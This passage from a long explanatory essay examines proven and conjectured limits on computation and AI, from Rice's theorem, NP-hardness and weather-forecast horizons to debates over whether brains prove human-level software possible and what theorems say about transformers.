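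Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation extended the result to almost everything a program might do. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide for all programs whether they have a given property of behaviour, unless every program has it or none does. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever prints "hello". To find out whether a program P stops, somebody could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" only if P stops, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same argument works, with small changes, for "ever deletes a file" or "calculates the right tax".

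So no tool can sort all programs into correct and faulty ones without sometimes making a mistake or failing to answer. Engineers choose which of these failures to accept. The Linux operating system, for instance, lets users load small programs into its core, but only after a checker has shown that they will finish. The checker rejects some harmless programs, and Linux programmers accept that to keep the system safe.

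Termination provers, such as AProVE from RWTH Aachen University, give no wrong answers but sometimes return "unknown". To show that a loop ends, they look for a whole number that gets smaller on every pass and can't fall below zero. This method can prove that many real programs stop. A famous exception is a program that takes a number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The program has stopped for every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, but nobody has proved that it always will.

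Checkers can do even better on software that programmers write to be easy to check. In 2003 a French tool called Astrée proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, with 132,000 lines of code, would never make errors such as dividing by zero. Rice's theorem didn't prevent this, because Airbus needed an answer about one carefully written program.

### Possible but too slow

A program can exist and still take too long to be useful, as with the search for a random password. The table compares a program that needs n³ steps for a problem of size n with one that needs 2ⁿ, on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

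| Size n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | a millionth of a second | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about a ten-thousandth of a second | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | a thousandth of a second | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Forty trillion years is nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. On a computer a thousand times faster, the n³ program could solve problems ten times as large in the same time, but the 2ⁿ program could go only from size 100 to size 110.

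Computer scientists call a problem tractable, roughly, if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. The class of yes-or-no problems that meet this standard is called P. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not it can quickly find one. Checking a completed sudoku takes about a minute, for example, but solving one may take all evening. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

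Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, including those that turn up in scheduling, design and logistics. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, has remained unproved since 1971. Some problems do provably take exponential time, such as working out who wins from a given position in chess on an n × n board.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would mean only that every program for an NP-hard problem is slow on some inputs, which might be inputs that nobody cares about.

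The standard NP-hard problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether a list of yes-or-no variables can be set so that a list of conditions all hold. Chip designers use it to check whether any combination of inputs makes a circuit give a wrong output. There may be a million variables, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, yet modern solvers often finish within hours. They fix one variable, work out what follows, and continue until they hit a contradiction. Then they trace the contradiction back to the few choices that caused it and add a new condition that forbids those choices together. Each new condition can rule out an enormous number of combinations. Real circuits have a lot of structure, so a few choices often determine the rest.

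The same solvers can fail on problems that look simple. A person sees at once that eleven pigeons can't fit into ten holes with at most one pigeon in each. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with the style of reasoning behind these solvers, the number of steps needed to show this grows exponentially with the number of holes. A program that can count solves the puzzle immediately, so Haken's result is a limit on that style of reasoning, not on programs in general.

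Protein folding is a more famous case. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. In a popular simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a grid, and the best fold brings together as many water-avoiding beads as possible. In 1998 two teams proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard. Their proofs don't rule out computers predicting the shapes of real proteins.

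AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, came close to laboratory accuracy on most of the proteins in an international test in 2020, with a median score of about 92 out of 100. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every possible string of beads. Evolution tends to weed out chains that don't fold reliably, so natural proteins are a special selection. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 shapes that biologists had already measured, rather than searching for the best fold from scratch. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because places in the chain that tend to change together over evolution probably touch in the folded shape.

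AlphaFold does worse on proteins with few known relatives. In 2021 its confidence score was high for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, although many of the rest are probably in stretches with no fixed shape to predict.

### What the data leave open

AlphaFold succeeds because nature has regularities, and the "no-free-lunch theorem" describes what learning would be like without them. Averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally, every learning method does equally well on cases outside its training data. David Wolpert proved a version of the theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for optimisation in 1997.

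Suppose a program has seen ten bits, all of them 1, and has to predict the eleventh. Only two eleven-bit sequences start with ten 1s, one ending in 1 and the other in 0. If the two are equally likely, any rule for predicting the last bit, including "same again", will be right half the time.

Wolpert's theorem rules out a learner that makes no assumptions at all, but people also rely on assumptions when they learn. It doesn't prove that no general learning program can exist, though it is sometimes cited as proof of that. The theorem counts all problems equally, and almost all possible sequences have no pattern. By the counting argument about compression, fewer than one sequence in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The actual world has regularities, such as seasons, grammar and gravity. A method that exploits them does well here, though it does worse in some hypothetical worlds.

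Missing information is a harder barrier, because it can keep every program from finding the answer even in a regular world. Suppose a survey of 100 people finds that 40 of the 50 who exercise sleep well, compared with 10 of the 50 who don't. If exercise improves sleep, getting everyone to exercise would raise the number of good sleepers from 50 to 80. If instead good sleep gives people the energy to exercise, the number would stay at 50. Both explanations fit the survey exactly.

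No program can tell from these figures which explanation is right. Surveying a billion people wouldn't help if the percentages stayed the same. In such cases, researchers who study cause and effect say that the data do not identify the causal structure.

An experiment would show whether exercise improves sleep or sleep merely leads to exercise. If researchers drew lots to decide who exercises, sleep could no longer influence the choice. An extra measurement might also be enough. Suppose people who live near a gym exercise more, and nothing else connects living near a gym with sleep. If exercise helps, they should also sleep better on average, but if sleep merely leads to exercise, they shouldn't. A better program might find such a clue in existing records, but it couldn't answer the question if the records didn't contain one.

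### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasters lack a great deal of information because nobody can measure every gust and cloud. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969) proposed that this puts a fixed limit on how far ahead they can forecast. He argued that two states of a fluid that differ by a tiny observational error will, after a finite time, differ as much as two states picked at random, and that reducing the initial error does not lengthen that time.

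Lorenz's model implies a stricter limit on forecasting than ordinary chaos does. If errors simply doubled every two days, each halving of the initial error would add two days to the forecast, with no limit on the total. In Lorenz's model, errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger motions, so each improvement adds less time than the one before. If the first added four days and each later one added half as much as the last, the total of 4 + 2 + 1 + … would never exceed eight days. Lorenz calculated that motions the size of a cumulus cloud are predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

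The familiar two-week figure for weather forecasts has a different origin. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a review of the early studies, traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who used a simulation of the global atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. The review also quotes estimates from the same decade of "perhaps three weeks" and "at least 3 weeks". It ends by comparing the limit to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Both are extrapolations from experience rather than fundamental physics.

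More detailed simulations also show a limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a physics-based weather model with ever smaller errors in its starting state. Each reduction lengthened the forecast steadily until the error was about a tenth of today's. Further reductions helped less and less, and forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In slides for a talk, *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz put the limit about one week beyond present forecasts. No theorem like Turing's establishes this limit. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes only that "it seems" impossible to predict beyond a fixed horizon, although the equations of fluid motion are deterministic.

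Vonich and Hakim (2025) set out to challenge the limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a Google neural network that was trained on reconstructions of the weather between 1979 and 2015 and forecasts in six-hour steps. They ran it from a recorded state of the atmosphere and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. Then they calculated backwards through the network how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, changed the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeated the process up to 100 times. They began with a two-day forecast and extended it three days at a time to fourteen days.

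They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020. The adjusted starting states cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%, with individual cases ranging from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the procedure to 32 days. Forecasts of the pressure pattern about five kilometres up then stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, which requires a correlation of at least 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from normal. Some skill was still detectable at 33 days. The adjustments were only about as large as the usual errors in estimating the atmosphere's state.

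But Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find those starting states. To adjust the state for 1 March so that it gave a good forecast for 30 March, they used the recorded weather of the whole month, which a forecaster on 1 March doesn't have. Vonich and Hakim say they have shown that such states exist but have no way to find them in real time. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, a news report for *Science*, also points out that they tested the method only on historical data.

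Their result would still matter if it showed that the atmosphere is predictable for a month. They argue that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond that. The argument works only if the adjusted states are closer to the truth than the original ones. The adjustments might instead have made up for faults in GraphCast, just as somebody whose rifle shoots to the left can hit the target by aiming to the right.

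To find out, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell most on day four, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. The comparison is slightly biased against the adjusted states, because GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the atmosphere and Pangu-Weather can use only one. Even so, it suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

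A follow-up by the same researchers weakens the case further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting times. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. So a close fit to past weather has the same defect as the survey of sleep and exercise, because it can't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

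In another run, Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast and the starting state together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Used on its own, the new starting state cut GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% for one found without this rule. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the correction is therefore probably real, though two models can share a fault. They now write that their newer work "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day result as evidence for a longer limit.

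This kind of model is also a flawed tool for studying the horizon. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors, in a physically consistent way. Some showed no horizon, and GraphCast showed one at 15 to 17 days only because of numerical noise. All the tests started from a single date in June 2021, so the exact figures may not hold for other weather.

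Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. These models learn from records that leave out small, fast motions, so they learn the average effect of those motions but not how errors grow in them. Pangu-Weather has versions that forecast in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps came much closer to showing the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. An AI model may therefore forecast well partly because it lacks the butterfly effect, and its smooth behaviour is poor evidence that the real atmosphere lacks it too.

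About two weeks is still the better-supported estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather can be forecast, but it could move by days or more as the simulations improve. Researchers have already had to abandon a much more drastic limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. That figure applied only to the method of searching the records for a day almost identical to today and reading off what happened next. Neural networks need only about forty years of records, partly because they can learn from similar events in other places.

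### Impossible with which tools?

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist by training who runs a software company, makes a similar point about mathematics in *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?*. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that nobody can square the circle, trisect an arbitrary angle or solve every quintic equation (one whose highest power is x⁵). Wolfram calls these "only impossibilities at a certain level of mathematical technology".

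The solutions of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 can't be written using only whole numbers, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots. But Charles Hermite solved the general quintic in 1858 with a more powerful tool, elliptic functions, according to *Why There's No Quintic Formula*. Anyone with a pocket calculator can also approximate the solution near 1.1673 by trial and improvement. Similarly, you cannot trisect every angle with a compass and a plain ruler, but you can if the ruler has two marks on it.

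The old theorems are still true, because each one applies only to specified tools. Wolfram's point matters less for Turing's theorem, which covers every possible program. Every known kind of computer, including a quantum computer, can solve only problems that an ordinary program could also solve with enough time and memory. To solve the halting problem, someone would have to find a physical process that no program can imitate and build a machine that uses it.

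## Does the human brain prove that human-level software is possible?

If there is a physical process that no program can imitate, the human brain is an obvious candidate. Most people who think only knowledge is missing assume the opposite. They take the brain to be an ordinary physical object and use it as an existence proof:

1. Human brains do the mental tasks in question.
2. A brain is a physical object and obeys the same laws as everything else.
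3. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object as closely as anyone likes.
4. So some program can simulate a brain and do those tasks.

The third step, with its condition about time and memory, comes from Deutsch, who calls it the universality of computation in the abridged essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. The philosopher John Searle had complained that people always compare the mind to their latest machine, once the steam engine, then the telegraph and now the computer. Deutsch replies that universality follows from the known laws of physics, so it is not a metaphor.

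A good enough simulation of a brain would answer a question as a person would, just as a simulated calculation gives the same total as a real one. One might doubt that the simulation would really think, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet, but the argument doesn't require it to. Whether it would be conscious is a separate question.

### Gödel and the human mathematician

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel shows that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a computer can simulate everything physical.

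Suppose a program prints theorems of arithmetic one after another, deriving them from fixed axioms by fixed rules. It is consistent if it never prints both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that amounts to "this program never prints G". If the program printed G, G would be false. The program can do enough arithmetic to check its own output, so it would eventually print the opposite of G too, and would be inconsistent. So if the program is consistent, it never prints G, and G is true.

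Suppose someone claims that a certain program can prove everything a human mathematician can. Lucas asks the mathematician to construct the G for that program. The program can't prove G, but she has followed the reasoning and can see that it is true. So the program doesn't match her, and the same argument works against any other program.

The standard reply is that she has shown only that G is true *if* the program is consistent, and the program can prove that too. To show that G is true, she must also know that the program is consistent. Since the program is supposed to reproduce all her mathematical thinking, she must know that her own thinking is consistent, and nobody knows that about themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared.

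Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed to him plainly true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. If people sometimes reason inconsistently, a program that imitates them can too, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit an inconsistent program. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine expected never to make mistakes could not also be intelligent.

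Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct individual slips, so his argument concerns only what they would accept as beyond doubt after reflection. But Frege had reflected on his axioms, and they were still inconsistent. Even if the beliefs that survive reflection are consistent, people might be running a sound program that they can't recognise as their own. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that it can never solve. The second possibility isn't absurd. People even have sentences like G of their own. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

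Penrose also needs a physical process that a computer can't simulate. He suggested that such a process takes place in tiny tubes inside nerve cells, and that an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity would describe it. Standard quantum mechanics would not be enough, since an ordinary computer can simulate it, though slowly. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in the brain would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Penrose's supporters dispute the calculation, but nobody has yet found a process of the kind he needs, in brains or anywhere else.

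### A system too complex to model

Someone can accept that the brain is physical and still deny that anyone could write human-level software. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call themselves materialists and reject the idea that intelligence involves anything non-physical. They object that programs carry out mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a brain.

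They divide systems into those whose behaviour people can describe with explicit equations and those that are complex in a technical sense. A complex system keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. Mathematics can describe such a system only partially and for limited purposes. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system and has to deal with a world full of such systems.

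The formal part of the case concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one example for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many examples at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $90, so a typical player loses about 5% a round and ends up with almost nothing. They argue that machine learning is reliable only if the data a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. If human behaviour is non-ergodic, this condition will always fail.

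The gamble doesn't support Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion, because a two-line program can simulate it perfectly. They recognise this and reply that real complex systems lack such regularity. But they still need to show that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns to learn from, which doesn't follow from non-ergodicity alone.

They have three objections to the existence proof itself. First, they correctly note that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Second, they argue that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles and their surroundings, and that nobody could measure that state. Third, they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open-ended world.

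The standard in the last objection is too high. A weather simulation can't predict the actual weather a month ahead, but it can produce a realistic month of weather. Likewise, a simulated brain would only have to behave as some competent person might, not predict what a particular person will do next year. People don't have a model that predicts the world either, yet their brains somehow respond well to situations that nobody prepared for, the ability that Landgrebe and Smith themselves define as intelligence.

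The objection about measurement is more serious, but it doesn't refute the existence proof. Landgrebe and Smith write that they don't claim a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable if they were known, and that their view allows for simulation in principle. So they accept that a suitable program may exist, but deny that anyone will ever obtain it. Yet they also describe AGI as "mathematically impossible".

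William Rapaport, a computer scientist and Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, had made this point against Landgrebe and Smith's 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) says "cannot" might mean either that no mathematics for modelling complex systems is currently known or that no such mathematics exists. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support it with evidence for the first. They repeatedly limit their claims to "existing" mathematics or to "known" types of model. They give the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof about brains. To rule out a future breakthrough, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport concludes that they have shown, at most, that the task is impossible in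 practice with today's methods.

He also doubts that AI needs a perfect model. The book objects that a machine might miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question, but people do both. It holds self-driving cars to the standard of a mathematical proof, when the sensible test is whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Similarly, a balloonist doesn't need to track the atoms in the balloon, and the extra detail would only get in the way.

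Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. In 2023 he thought that statistical learning would not be enough without other methods, but his reply still defeats their claim that human-level software is impossible. They can still predict that nobody will ever find a good enough model, though results from training have already weakened that prediction. Engineers obtained a usable, if partial, model of English conversation by fitting a network to text, without anyone writing down equations for it.

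### A proof that learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour therefore exists. But they claim to have proved that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, which they say rules out training as a route to human-level AI.

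They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The program she produces can be no longer than a fixed limit, K.

The situations are strings of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A of length at most K for which

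Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like. If there were four possible behaviours and one was human-like, the fraction would be 25%, and Ingenia's program would need to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her chance of finding such a program can also be small, within the same kind of limit.

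The proof that this is intractable uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. They are promised that either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly from the string, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They must say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard.

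If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviour. She could then test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this several times and keep the best result. A good predictor would exist if and only if the best program clearly beat random guessing. This would be a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists. They infer that any AI made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call today's systems "decoys".

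The proof depends on the unproved conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, but Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the main difficulty is the distribution D.

Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, first replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Every mathematical step stays the same, so the proof would also show that no one can train a program to label those photographs, though researchers did so in 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. This is because the proof assumes nothing about human behaviour except that a computer could generate the examples quickly.

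In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that meets that assumption. A method that learns human behaviour doesn't have to work on arbitrary strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, so Ingenia could have such a method and still be unable to solve that problem. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce, and Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s. Similarly, the theorem about folding strings of beads covers arbitrary strings, whereas AlphaFold succeeded with natural proteins.

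Beating chance is a low bar, and at least for predicting the next word, it is trivial. A program that continues every English text with "the", however long the text, will produce a word that a person might have written far more often than one that picks random words from a dictionary. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that this is a tiny part of human behaviour, but then they would have to say something in the proof about the rest.

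One way to repair the argument that Guerzhoy considers is to show that human behaviour is so varied that D might as well be arbitrary. He finds this implausible, because people's chess moves follow the rules of chess and their sentences mostly follow grammar. Van Rooij and colleagues stress the condition that a computer can generate the data quickly, but this excludes too little. It allows behaviour scrambled by a cryptographic function, which no known method can learn from examples.

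Another repair would focus on the hardest parts of human behaviour. People can carry out long algorithms with pen and paper, and some of these may be impossible to learn from their results alone. But learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps, or computer code for the same algorithm. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that is missing from the data, so being unable to do so hardly counts as a failure to be human-like.

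Guerzhoy says that he has not proved the opposite either. Human behaviour may still turn out to be too hard to learn from data, and researchers may never find a network whose built-in assumptions suit it. Whether learning from data can work as a method remains an open question until somebody proves something about D itself.

### The price of running it

These critics' objections don't refute the weakest version of the existence proof, though it relies on Deutsch's principle, which depends on the laws of physics as people now know them. The proof doesn't show how much computation the software would need, and a literal simulation could need an absurd amount. To describe 300 two-state quantum particles exactly, an ordinary computer may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A brain has around 10²⁶ particles, so if the only suitable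 program tracked every one of them in this way, it would be useless.

There is good reason to expect a human-level program that needs less computation, because the brain itself works with limited resources. Cognitive scientists generally accept that people's mental abilities are limited to what they can do in a realistic time with the resources they have, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis. A theory of thought could not be right if it required millions of years and more particles than the universe contains. Van Rooij has defended this thesis herself, and her proof is compatible with it. In her view, a human-like program might need little computation to run and still be hopelessly hard to find.

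In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation software would need to match the brain. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, each second. If simulating the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, which is about what one H100 chip can do. The range is wide, and it could be too low if chemical changes inside the cells matter more than he assumed. The brain also uses much less power than the chip, about 20 watts compared with 700.

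### More than human

A brain can show only that brain-level performance is possible. Aaronson goes further in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, asking readers to imagine something that surpasses the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a shortage of energy all limited the size of the human brain, and nothing in our ancestors' lives selected for skill at algebraic number theory. Aaronson sees no reason why evolution should have come anywhere near the physical limit.

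Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks there are many separate mechanisms, each good for certain problems, and no single quantity called intelligence that engineers can keep increasing. He compares superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine and would recognise, but steroids make people stronger without leading to X-ray vision. He also points out that simple programs have recalled strings of digits far better than people since the 1970s, and that this did not help them cure cancer.

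His comparison is a fair warning against treating an imagined ability as a design. But it doesn't show that human ability is the limit, and Aaronson needs no new theory of intelligence for some kinds of improvement. If a program could do what a brain does, running it ten times as fast would fit a year of thinking into about five weeks, and a thousand copies could work on different parts of a problem. It is much less certain that such a program could also have insights no person could ever reach, because no example exists.

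### What the search cost evolution

The existence proof also doesn't show how to find the program. Deutsch has some hope because chimpanzees, he argues, lack the human ability to create explanations, so the information that produces it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. There are about 35 million single-letter differences, which would fit into roughly nine megabytes. But those differences modify an ape's brain, which nobody knows how to program either, so even a small change to it may be hard to discover.

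Evolution did find the design, without understanding anything. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2020 draft report how much computation it used. She multiplied the combined activity of all nervous systems alive at a typical moment, most of them in creatures as simple as tiny worms, by the billion years or so since nervous systems appeared:

10²⁵ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

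That is about a hundred trillion times the rough figure for training GPT-6 Astra. The 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in 2026, at 10¹³ operations per joule, would need about five billion years to do it, longer than the Earth has existed. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, which were already there in natural evolution.

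An engineer does not need to repeat all that. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and most of those worms were under no pressure to become clever. An animal's early death is very little evidence about which of its genes were at fault, because often the animal was merely unlucky. An engineer training a neural network can calculate from a single batch of mistakes which way to adjust each of billions of numbers. Engineers can also copy a successful design in an afternoon and borrow ideas from existing brains.

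Even so, 10⁴¹ isn't a safe upper limit. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that however rarely intelligence evolves, people could only find themselves on a planet where it had. If it evolves on one suitable planet in a million, someone repeating evolution's search should expect to run it about a million times before it succeeds. Crows and octopuses evolved problem-solving ability separately, which suggests that at least part of the route to intelligence was not a fluke. But as far as anyone knows, science and complex language have evolved only once.

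## Do the proofs about language models show what they can never do?

The brain may prove that some program can do what people do, but that program need not be a language model. Researchers have proved several theorems about what language models can't do, and people sometimes cite them as evidence that the technology has reached its limit. Each theorem rests on assumptions and doesn't apply to a program that breaks one of them. An older theorem about sorting is a good guide to interpreting the newer ones.

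### Sorting a million numbers

Suppose a program must sort items and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. Three items have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons have at most four combined outcomes, which is too few to tell six orders apart. Any such program will sometimes need a third comparison. In general, n items have n! possible orders and k comparisons have at most 2ᵏ combined outcomes, so the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or roughly n log₂ n. For a million items, this minimum is about 18.5 million comparisons.

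Radix sort sorts numbers without comparing them to each other. To sort six-digit numbers, it puts each one into one of ten piles according to its last digit, stacks the piles in order, and repeats this with the next digit to the left. Numbers that land in the same pile keep the order they already had, so everything is sorted after six passes. Sorting a million numbers this way means placing a number in a pile six million times.

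The theorem about comparisons is still true, but it limits only methods that sort by comparing items. Radix sort avoids the limit by reading the items' digits, so it works only on items that have digits. If a judge is ranking a thousand wines and can tell only which of two tastes better, some rankings will take her at least 8,530 comparisons, whatever scheme she uses.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

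Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, and further arithmetic then changes each list separately. A layer can process all the tokens of a text at the same time, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel. But the number of layers is fixed, so a model that has to answer immediately can do only that many steps in a row, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand.

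Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a set number. They assumed that the number of bits a transformer uses to store each value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under that assumption, a few layers of gates can do all the arithmetic in one layer of the transformer, however long the input is. So a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a circuit of some fixed depth can, although the circuit may get wider as the input gets longer. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

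Shallow circuits can do quite a lot, including multiplying and sorting, but they probably can't do tasks in which each step depends on the one before. An example is working out the final order of five different cups in a row after a long list of instructions such as "swap the first cup and the fourth". A person would carry out the swaps one by one. A parallel machine can be quicker by merging each pair of neighbouring instructions into a single rearrangement, then merging those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. It needs about 10 rounds of merging for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with the list, so a network that works this way eventually runs out of layers.

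The list may have to be very long, though. If each round took four layers, a network with 100 layers could do 25 rounds, enough for 33 million instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their results apply to "large enough" inputs and answers that must be exactly right, and that a transformer might easily solve small cases of the same problems.

The mathematics also has a gap, because nobody has proved that shallow threshold circuits can't track the cups by some cleverer method. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) write in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that mathematicians don't even know whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of tractable problems. The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P for three of the six tasks that Merrill and Sabharwal list as out of reach, including solving systems of linear equations exactly. For satisfiability, it assumes that TC⁰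 is smaller than NP, which is also unproved.

Newer work has the same gap. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of a school subject depends on its prerequisites, which have prerequisites of their own. It leaves open whether general threshold circuits, and therefore standard transformers, can work through a deep tree of prerequisites.

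At least one task can be ruled out without relying on an unproved conjecture. That task is computing the permanent, a number calculated from a square table much like the determinant but without the minus signs. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that a strictly defined version of these shallow circuits can't compute it, and later proofs placed transformers within that version. This limit matters little in practice, because nobody knows a fast way to compute the permanent of a large table on any computer.

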